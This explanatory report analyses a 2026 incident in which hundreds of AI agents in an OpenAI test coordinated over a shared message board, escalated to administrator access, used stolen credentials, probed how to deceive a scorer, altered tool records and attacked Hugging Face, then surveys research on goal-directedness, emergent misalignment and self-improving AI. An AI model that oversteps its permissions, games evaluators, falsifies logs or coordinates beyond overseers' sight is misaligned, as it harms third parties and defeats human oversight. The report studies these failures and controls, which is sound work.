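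The two reports differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI presents it as a search for the solutions to the test. METR concludes that the agents mainly sought information about how the automated scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. Hiding the solutions would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but an agent looking for ways to deceive the scorer would still have a reason to search.

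METR's evidence also has limits. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR says the analysis contained errors and may have presented the agents too charitably. On the forum LessWrong, where the report appears as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter criticised OpenAI's terms of access and called for investigators with full editorial independence.

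### What an agent may do, and on whose authority

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw in each task, but their technical permissions were much broader. In May, agents in training had already left one another messages in the package store without exploiting any flaw. They used a shared password that OpenAI had provided so that they could install software. A password that only allowed them to read approved packages would have let them install software without letting them write to the store.

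OpenAI has since limited outbound connections to approved destinations and added independent barriers for risky work. It also recommends that customers let a second model review actions that need special permission. In preliminary tests, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each incident transcript OpenAI examined. A reviewer can help only if the scaffold sends it the action before execution.

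Rules about which tools an agent may use leave open who may tell it to use them. Agents used the message board to give one another assignments, place "holds" on shared equipment and announce plans that others could veto, although nobody at OpenAI had given the board any authority. One coordinating agent accounted for about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments from it, directly or through others. Another agent treated the lack of a "hold" on the board as permission to use stolen credentials.

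Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point to the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It covers how far an agent's authority extends and when the agent may delegate work to someone else. A similar rule for software could be that an agent may pass on only permissions it has received. A refund assistant that may pay out 50 euros could then authorize another program to pay 20 euros, but not 500. An access system would have to enforce the rule, because a persuasive message from another agent may lead a model to break it.

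### Logs and attribution

To assign responsibility for an action, an investigator needs to know which agent took it and who launched that agent. The shared password made this harder because many agents appeared under the same credentials. Agents named themselves on the board, but anyone could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 then adopted cryptographic signatures, which let others check that messages came from the holder of the same secret key but did not connect that key to a person at OpenAI.

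METR could later trace almost any message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. But the transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, an agent ran small tests that made a tool's recorded activity differ from what actually happened. METR found no extensive falsification but could not rule it out. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts and those logs were different records, which neither report makes clear.

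For this reason, the agent's own account of a tool call is not enough. The service that carries out the action can keep a separate record, as a bank does of a shop's payments. The retailer could then compare the refund assistant's transcript with the bank statement and investigate any difference. This works only if the agent cannot write to both records.

### Who can interrupt an agent

OpenAI had the technical means to stop the agents and several chances to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents used the store so heavily that it failed,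 and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, revoked credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had begun communicating again.

OpenAI says its incident leaders did not recognise the importance of the message board at the time. An alarm is of limited use if the person who receives it cannot tell what it means or lacks clear authority to stop an expensive test. A rule set in advance, such as stopping every run in which agents leave their assigned environment, would have made the decision on 27 June easier.

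Hugging Face blocked the attackers on 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to investigate. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had already stopped early on 12 July. METR does not know why but suspects an unexpected external process, so the sudden fall in activity is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI had the attack under control.

Ending a run also leaves the agent's changes in place. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. To interrupt an agent fully, staff have to stop its processes, cancel its credentials and remove what it has stored or altered.

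### How many agents there are

Thousands of copies of one network can run at once. In the loop's notation, two copies have the same θ but different inputs x, and each takes its own series of actions. Counting each run as one agent gives about 1,200 agents on the message board, even though they used only two known models. Runs of the same model can behave differently. The LessWrong copy of METR's report describes one agent that declined to join the attack because, in its written reasoning, it identified the activity as malicious.

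Counting each run as a separate agent is less natural when runs share their work. One agent on the board handed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger computing budget, and the second agent continued the project. An investigator who wants to know how the project developed has to treat the two runs as one history. OpenAI goes further and calls the whole group an "agent collective". That description fits the coordinated attack, but people are still responsible for launching the runs and granting their permissions.

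The apparent rate of misbehaviour also depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were about 58% of the agents on the board. Among the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. The attackers would be a far smaller share of all the agents OpenAI launched, for example 3.5% if there had been 20,000. But most of those agents never used the board, so the low figure does not show that they would have declined to join.

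Nor did the 533 agents provide 533 independent observations of the model. They used mostly the same parameters and read one another's messages. Statisticians adjust for such similarity with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of observations, ρ is the correlation between any two of them, and n_eff is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. If ρ were only 0.1, the 533 agents would be worth about 10 independent ones. The real value of ρ is unknown. To estimate how often the model joins such attacks, researchers would need to repeat the test with separate groups that cannot communicate.

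Knowing how many runs or names there are is not enough to shut agents down, because anyone who holds the weights can start more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as internal-only, so OpenAI could at least search for copies on its own computers. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down and the weights were locked. Six days later, they found another saved version still in use.

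## Whether an agent that takes actions has goals of its own

Companies call software an agent if it carries out a series of steps. In alignment theory, "agent" usually means something that pursues an outcome and changes its actions when the way to reach that outcome changes. A clearer name for this second kind is "goal-directed agent".

The retailer's refund assistant is an agent, but it may not be goal-directed. Suppose the retailer owes a customer 120 euros and the payment software rejects anything above 50. An assistant that only repeats steps it learned in training may report that the payment failed, while one that pursues the outcome "this customer receives 120 euros" may send three payments of 40. Both would leave the same logs as long as no refund exceeded 50 euros, so the retailer could not tell from those logs whether its assistant would get around the cap.

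### Expected utility, Dennett and the causal test

Decision theory has the most exact definition. A goal-directed agent has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome o a number, and beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action a. It takes the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) U(o)

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use the example of a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse chooses a direction but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. If finding the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility 0, then

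EU(right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

EU(left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A mouse that maximises expected utility therefore chooses right. But nobody can look up the utility function of a mouse or a computer program.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoided this difficulty with his "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires. An observer is justified in taking the stance if it helps to explain and predict behaviour. METR took this stance when it explained the attack on Hugging Face as a search for information about the test's scorer. The stance requires no particular mechanism inside the thing, so it is easy to apply but also very permissive. Kenton and colleagues mention a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. An observer could predict the rock's effect by supposing that it wants to stop the water, but the rock would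 do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

Their own definition excludes the rock. It defines an agent, in the goal-directed sense, as something that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A researcher can test the mouse by moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and giving the mouse time to learn this. A mouse that pursues cheese will start to choose left. In a harder test, the researcher leaves the cheese on the right and makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four and has to choose left to end up on the right. An animal that simply walks towards the smell of cheese would pass the first test but fail this one.

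### Testing a thermostat and the refund assistant

To test a thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude something similar about programs that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to a changed environment, while the finished program, with its parameters fixed, generally does not.

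A comparable change for the refund assistant would be an update to the payment software that makes the refund command charge the customer instead of paying her.

| What the test covers | Response to the change | Goal-directed on this test? |
|---|---|---|
| The installed thermostat | Switches on the cooling heater in a cold room | No |
| The thermostat and its designers | The designers build a different thermostat | Yes |
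| The refund assistant, if the tool returns only "done" | Keeps charging customers | No evidence that it is |
| The refund assistant, if the tool returns the customer's new balance | May stop and try another way to pay | Yes, if it adapts |
| The refund assistant and its training | Training penalises the charges until the assistant stops making them | Yes |

The fourth row is the difficult one. The parameters are fixed, but the new balance enters the network's input at the next step and can change the next command. On a strict reading, the policy is the same and has only received a different input. But Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people adapt when told that their actions have new consequences. By their account, people can be told this in ordinary language. By that standard, an assistant that adapts to a message about the balance also counts as an agent. This reading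 is more useful to the retailer, which wants to know how the assistant will react when a new limit changes what its commands do.

Passing the test does not show which goal the assistant has. An assistant that stops charging customers might be trying to protect their money, win their approval or make the task record look complete. The retailer could distinguish these goals by making a refund fail while the customer's screen shows a success message. An assistant trying to protect the customer's money would report the failure, but one seeking approval might not.

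### What the coherence argument establishes

Some writers have argued that any sufficiently capable AI will be goal-directed, whatever its designers intended. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes this as the claim that advanced AI will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

The argument starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Imagine a purchasing program that prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one euro for each switch to a supplier it prefers. If it starts with A, a salesman can move it to C, then to B, then back to A, leaving it with its original contract and three euros less. A capable AI would presumably avoid such guaranteed losses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anything whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency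 conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The conclusion is that a capable AI will maximise a utility function and therefore pursue goals.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his objection as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

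A simple construction proves the first premise. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Some utility functions give a system the highest possible score whatever it does. A robot arm that twitches at random maximises such a function, but it will not try to stop an engineer from unplugging it. The purchasing program's trades also count as consistent if its utility depends on the sequence of trades instead of the contract it ends up with. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour.

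If an AI's preferences concern outcomes, such as which contract it holds and how much money it has left, then circular trades are a loss and the theorem describes how it should choose between uncertain options. The theorem gives no reason to expect such preferences, so the case for goal-directed AI has to rest on evidence about how people build AI, including training and commercial demand. A developer who rewards a purchasing program for its bank balance at the end of the month will train the circular trades out of it. OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded its internal research model for getting round obstacles, which is also a reward for results.

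Grace argues that there is still pressure towards coherence, because something that already cares about outcomes, but inconsistently, would get more of what it wants by removing the inconsistencies. The *Comment* likewise accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. The pressure Grace describes requires some concern for outcomes at the start, so it could make a partly goal-directed AI more goal-directed but would not affect the twitching arm.

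An agent may also lack a single fixed goal. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* gives the example of mammals, which evolution selected for reproductive success. Play, friendship and fear helped them reproduce, yet mammals seem to value such things for their own sake. Training an AI for one objective may similarly give it several values that conflict or apply only in some situations. Such an AI could still cause harm in pursuit of any one of them, but its behaviour would be harder to predict from the objective its developers chose.

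### AI that advises without acting

If the danger comes from goal-directed agents, developers could try to build powerful AI that is not a goal-directed agent. Holden Karnofsky, then a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example of "tool AI" was Google Maps, which searches for the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. The program optimises the route but does nothing to get the car to its destination.

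Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will turn tools into agents. Waiting for a person to approve every step slows an AI down, so a company that lets its AI act will outperform one that does not. He also argued that acting makes an AI better at thinking, because it can choose what data to collect, what experiments to run and what to calculate next.

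Eric Drexler offered another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected companies to develop a growing range of AI services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. One might translate, another might design circuits, and others might automate parts of AI research. Some could act on the world. He argued that together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, without any single AI pursuing long-term aims of its own.

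Developers have since added tools to their chat models and now sell agents, which supports Gwern's position on the commercial question. Drexler was right that products combine several components, but companies mostly build them on a few general-purpose models instead of many narrow ones. Neither development settles whether these agents are goal-directed.

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues revived the idea of non-agentic AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the actions available to an AI. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals and few affordances. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities, and it could act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*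 (2025) calls this approach an architectural bet because it relies on directing growing capability into explanation instead of action.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats each of the three components as a matter of degree. This makes the proposal more realistic, since even a program that only prints probabilities affects the world when people act on them. Suppose a program publishes the chance that a bank will fail, and its developer rewards it whenever a confident forecast comes true. If a forecast of failure makes customers withdraw their money and the bank fails as a result, the program can learn that alarming forecasts earn rewards, and so acquire something like a goal even though it has no tools.

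Bengio addresses this danger with a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads the research, summarises it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Training never rewards the predictor for what its answers bring about, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. The program that forecasts bank failures would not be rewarded for causing one. Training also distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor can explain why people write what they do without adopting their aims. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, which training does not encourage. Under stated assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is extremely small.

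The result concerns only the predictor. LawZero acknowledges that it does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that contain the predictor. In the formula for expected utility, an honest predictor supplies P(o | a). If a user supplies U, a short program can query the predictor about every available action and carry out the one with the highest expected utility. The whole system would then be goal-directed, and could pass the causal test, although the predictor has no goals. LawZero wants separate, auditable code to handle actions, with a guardrail that withholds answers it classifies as too risky. The safety of the whole system would then depend on the code and the guardrail as well as on the proof.

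*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the proposal would run into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI, and that its training method has practical and theoretical problems. Gwern's argument also applies to the proposal. LawZero itself is now researching agentic extensions of the predictor, which suggests that advice alone will not satisfy the demand for AI that acts.

### What would hold the goals of a language-model agent

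Suppose the refund assistant keeps paying more than the policy allows. A goal of pleasing customers might come from a line in the system prompt, from training that rewarded high satisfaction scores, or from the generous character the model plays in conversation. It might also come from the system as a whole, for example a stored note that an earlier overpayment pleased a customer. The retailer can delete a line or a note in a minute, but it cannot remove the effects of training that way.

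The pseudonymous writer Janus argued in *Simulators* (2022) that a model trained only to predict text is more like a set of physical laws than a person. The laws determine how a scene develops, and characters in the scene can have aims that the laws do not. On this account, when a prompt begins a conversation with a ruthless banker, the model produces a character who pursues money. That goal belongs to the character, or persona, and not to the model, which would continue a conversation with a monk just as readily.

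Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a related account in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an example. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model may say that it has thought of one, but if a user regenerates its last answer, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, because no object was fixed in advance. They still warned that a played character can do real harm. If an agent with access to email and a bank account plays someone who fears being shut down, its messages and payments have real effects.

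Both accounts fit a purely pre-trained model best. Fine-tuning makes one character, the helpful assistant, far more likely than the rest, and research in 2025 and 2026 examined how stable that character is. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The model then also gave hostile answers to some unrelated questions, such as ones about the future of humans and AI. The effect disappeared when the training examples had the same code but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would write the code.

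In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found supporting evidence inside the network, where some patterns of activation correspond to characters, including a "toxic" one that largely controlled the effect. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the activations for hundreds of roles in three open-weight models and found that the main difference between roles was how closely each resembled the usual assistant. Pushing the activations away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities.

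These experiments make the choice between parameters and persona less clear-cut, because fine-tuning changes the parameters, the parameters determine which persona is likely, and the persona affects what the agent does. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) leaves open whether anything in the model besides the persona has aims. At one extreme, the network has no aims of its own, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the persona. At the other, the network has its own aims and plays the assistant only when this serves them. Conversations with the assistant cannot settle this, because both views predict the same friendly replies in ordinary use.

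There is now direct evidence that instructions matter from moment to moment during short tasks. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight programming model 253 tasks, each with two to four operations to write in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. Attention heads are the parts of a network that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position, and the outputs of 122 of them encoded the next operation. The same model, in a separate run, could use these outputs from three word fragments before the code for an operation began to describe that operation correctly about 90% of the time. When the researchers transplanted the outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++, which shows that the heads encoded what to do and not just which words to write.

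The network cannot carry such a state forward indefinitely, because each transfer to a later position uses up one of its layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model rereads the task description at each step, compares it with the code so far and computes what remains. When they changed what the heads read from the description partway through an operation, the model switched to a different operation.

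If the refund assistant works this way, its short-term goals are largely in its input. An employee could redirect it by editing the instructions, and so could an attacker who manages to insert text. The experiment provides less evidence about tendencies that training puts into the parameters, because all the tasks came from the prompt. To get round the 50-euro cap, an assistant would have to keep pursuing a sub-goal past unexpected obstacles, which models of this size did not do reliably.

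An aim can also outlast any single run, as when one agent in the Hugging Face incident continued another's project from its notes.

### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

An agent may fail because it lacks the necessary ability or because it makes little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

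GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, whose heights it can measure only imprecisely. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm and that the model's measuring skill should allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A clumsy model can score 1 if it does its best.

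The researchers estimated R* by testing each skill separately. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 trials for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Telling a model in the system prompt to "really go for it" improved results, but not enough to reach full goal-directedness.

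The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which supports treating goal-directedness as a lasting property of a model. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the models date from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to agents in use now. The measure also covers only the goal given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may have learned to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score is therefore not reassuring, because it can mean that the model is pursuing a different goal.

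In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent based on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B found its way through grids with walls. Its moves got worse as the grids became larger and more crowded, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

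The agent thus at least sometimes treated an object that usually helps as if it were worth having for itself. Someone who had watched only the runs with a door might have thought that it wanted only to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from the network's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly fitted this map. Comparing the moves with the map helps to separate ability from aims, because an agent with a wrong map can take a wrong turn while still heading for the goal.

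In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. They return to the mouse and ask what its goal is. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and the same path through the maze fits all three. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every path is then optimal, so random wandering counts as perfect pursuit of the goal unless the definition excludes outcomes that the mouse cannot affect. Adding a second mouse quickly makes the calculation unmanageable, because each animal's best move depends on what the other will do. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

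Their objection is strong against any claim to have found an AI's one true goal, but weaker against a narrower test. The retailer can find out whether its assistant splits payments to get around the cap without deciding whether the assistant wants customers to have money or to be happy. It can run the assistant on 100 refunds above the limit and count how many it splits.

### Whether language agents lower the risk

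In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built on language models make such a catastrophe less likely. Such an agent stores its goals in ordinary language and calls a language model repeatedly to plan and act. They say its behaviour can therefore be predicted the way people's can, from what it appears to want and believe. Their argument does not depend on whether these beliefs and desires are genuine.

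Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini name three problems that language agents ease. The first is reward misspecification, in which developers reward something slightly different from what they want. With a language agent, a retailer can write "refund customers according to this policy" instead of expressing the policy as a numerical score. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The third is uninterpretability, which language agents ease because people can read a plan in English but not a list of parameters. They estimate that the rise of language agents should lower the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned advanced AI by about a factor of ten.

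A reader of the version Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted to the Alignment Forum commented that agents that reason in readable text might be too slow to compete with other designs. The reader also said that an attacker might target the underlying model, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had thought would be hard to prevent in a similar scheme, and that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had not explained how the world would get from well-behaved language agents to lasting safety.

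Another critic, Yum, objected that an agent that reliably does what people ask will also do what criminals ask, so progress on alignment could make the world less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI. This reply defends the original claim, but whether language agents make the world safer overall also depends on how much the risk of misuse rises, which the factor of ten does not include.

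The incidents of 2026 bear on the argument more directly than these replies. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had readable instructions and knowingly went beyond them, so a goal written in plain language did not determine what they did, at least after OpenAI's training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view of interpretability holds up better, because METR could reconstruct much of the attack from the plans and messages the agents had written in English. But investigators read those transcripts weeks later, too late to stop the attack.

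## What self-modifying AI means, and how much of it exists

The parameters of a deployed agent usually stay fixed while it works, and its developers decide how the next version will differ. A self-modifying AI makes some lasting changes to itself that developers would otherwise make. Existing examples range from computer viruses that disguise their code to research systems that change how they modify themselves. Many writers on AI risk have in mind a stronger form, in which a machine grows more capable with every version without human help.

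### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

Some computer viruses rewrite their own code so that security software will not recognise them, but the new code does what the old code did. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls this self-modification. Self-improvement makes a program better at its task. A genetic algorithm, for example, produces many variants of a solution, scores them and makes new variants from the best. The solutions improve, but the method of producing them stays the same. In recursive self-improvement, the program also gets better at improving itself.

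Some processes look recursive but fall short of this. Yampolskiy imagines an optimiser, a program that makes other programs run faster, working on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it would gain nothing. Each pass uses the improved optimiser, but it still searches for the same kinds of savings and runs out of them. An AI that buys more memory does not qualify either, because the purchase leaves it no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to design a faster kind of memory.

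Yampolskiy's full standard is higher still, requiring a truly recursive system's improvements to grow over time instead of running into diminishing returns. In 2015 he knew of no working software that met this standard, and he considered it unproven that any could.

It is also unclear what "self" refers to if each version replaces most of the previous version's code. Yampolskiy suggests that such a program is trying to create a different program that is better at achieving the same goals. He calls the process direct if the system makes every change itself, and indirect if several AIs, or AIs and human scientists, make the changes together. In 2015, computer scientists were already doing a limited version of the indirect kind by using steadily better software to build better AI. Yampolskiy hesitates to call that self-improvement, because the scientists themselves stay the same.

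### Good's designer, the seed AI and the Gödel machine

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument about machines that design better machines as a sequence. AI₀ produces a slightly more capable AI₁, which produces AI₂, and so on until some AIₙ is far beyond human ability. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI.

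A small calculation shows how much depends on that thesis. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 points better on some scale. If each later gain is 10% larger than the one before, the total gain passes 1,000 points after 26 steps. If each is half the one before, the total never exceeds 20 points. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised the problem of diminishing returns in 2016. He added that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it.

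Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This is true, but it gives little support to the idea of an explosion, because that series needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Fast growth, slow growth and a ceiling are all mathematically possible, so we need evidence about the size of successive gains to decide between them.

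Good started from a machine that already surpasses every human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", proposed starting with a less capable program, which he called a seed AI, that can understand and revise its own design. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), Yudkowsky required such a program to expand its capacity to improve, and did not count gains at a task alone.

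The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea its strictest form in the Gödel machine, which he first described in 2003. The machine runs a program that does its ordinary work and, alongside it, a search for mathematical proofs about its own code. It installs a rewrite only after it has proved that

V(switch) > V(stay)

V(switch) is the expected utility of installing the new code now. V(stay) is the expected utility of keeping the present code and continuing the search. Since V(stay) already includes any better rewrite the search might find later, a proof that V(switch) is greater also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. The machine can replace the proof searcher by the same rule, so it can also improve how it searches for improvements.

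Nobody has made this work on a realistic problem. A useful proof would have to cover the machine's hardware, its surroundings and everything the new code might do in them, and a blind search for such proofs takes far too long. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that practical systems now rely on statistical tests instead of proof.

These proposals also differ in what happens to the original AI. A Gödel machine overwrites itself, so the old version is gone unless somebody kept a copy. Good's machine still exists after it designs a better one. When a laboratory uses a language model to help build the next one, the older model's parameters stay the same, and people decide whether to train and release its successor. In that case, the laboratory as a whole, including its staff and computers, gets better at producing AI.

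### Policy, learning rules and the procedure that revises them

A definition that researchers can apply to current systems comes from Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. They divide a learning system into three parts:

- h is the policy, which covers everything that determines how the system does its tasks. It can include a model's parameters, prompts, stored memories and tools.
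- B is the "inductive bias", or learning rules. These determine how experience changes the policy, for example by selecting the examples for training.
- U is the procedure that revises B. (It has nothing to do with a utility function.)

Let t count the cycles of improvement. In each cycle, the system first updates its policy:

hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁; Bₜ)

In words, the learning process A takes the old policy and new experience E, follows the current learning rules, and produces a new policy. The system then revises its rules:

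(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

The current procedure, U, takes the learning rules, the new policy and feedback F on how well things went, and produces new learning rules and a new version of itself. The process is recursive, with U on both sides of the equation, because the new version makes the next revision. Any part for which the system accepts no change keeps its old value.

Pu and colleagues illustrate the three parts with variants of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. One variant adds a lasting instruction to its own prompt to run the tests before submitting. This changes h but leaves the model's parameters, the learning rules and the revision procedure as they were. A reminder that applied only to the current patch would not count, because it would not carry over to the next task.

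Another variant changes how it learns. It uses a rule to choose which records of past work to train on, and it revises that rule to include more corrected examples of missed tests. Its revision procedure counts the failures, proposes one new rule, and checks the policy produced by a trial training run. The agent keeps the rule if the policy passes. This changes B and therefore every policy the agent learns later.

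In the recursive variant, the agent replaces the procedure that revised the rule. The new procedure searches through several candidate rules instead of deriving one from the failure counts. The agent tests it over whole cycles of improvement and compares the resulting policies with those from the old procedure. If they are better, the agent keeps the new procedure and uses it again, which changes U. Both procedures must have the same total computing budget, since a search through ten rules might otherwise win only because it used ten times as much.

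The distinction depends on what a component does, not on what it is made of. A prompt that tells the agent to run tests belongs to h, while a prompt that selects training examples belongs to B. Promptbreeder, a program from 2023, falls between the second variant and the recursive one. It evolves both the prompts for solving tasks and the prompts that rewrite them, but its designers fixed the method for changing the rewriting prompts. Pu and colleagues therefore classify it as changing B under a constant U.

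Even the recursive variant doesn't change its task, its standards for accepting a change or its training algorithm, which all come from outside. The definition requires only that the process aim at sustained gains, so an agent that revised U once, gained 2% and then got stuck would meet Pu and colleagues' definition but not Yampolskiy's.

### Two systems that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits itself, but uses tests instead of proofs. It starts from one coding agent built on a language model. The agent modifies its own code, and software scores the new version on programming tasks and stores it in an archive. The next round can start from any agent in the archive, but agents that score well are more likely to be chosen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the archive as a growing tree of agents,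 which lets the search follow several branches at once. Mediocre agents stay available because a later change may turn one into a good agent.

The same agent solves the programming tasks and writes the modifications, so becoming a better programmer also makes it better at modifying itself. A change in h is then partly a change in U. But a fixed routine, written by the researchers, examines past results and sets what the agent works on next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fixed step limits the machine, and that the machine's success depends on the task being programming. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

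Adding a program to improve the fixed routine would not solve the problem, because that program would also be fixed. Zhang and colleagues instead put everything into one editable program, a "hyperagent". It contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. They compared it with the original Darwin Gödel Machine and with a version they had adapted by hand to each new task. The table shows scores before and after. The scores for Hyperagents, and all scores on the last two tasks, are medians of five runs.

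| Task | Darwin Gödel Machine | Adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 50 training tasks | 0.140 → 0.380 | not needed | 0.140 → 0.340 |
| Programming, full benchmark | 0.142 → 0.307 | not needed | 0.084 → 0.267 |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.590 | 0.0 → 0.710 |
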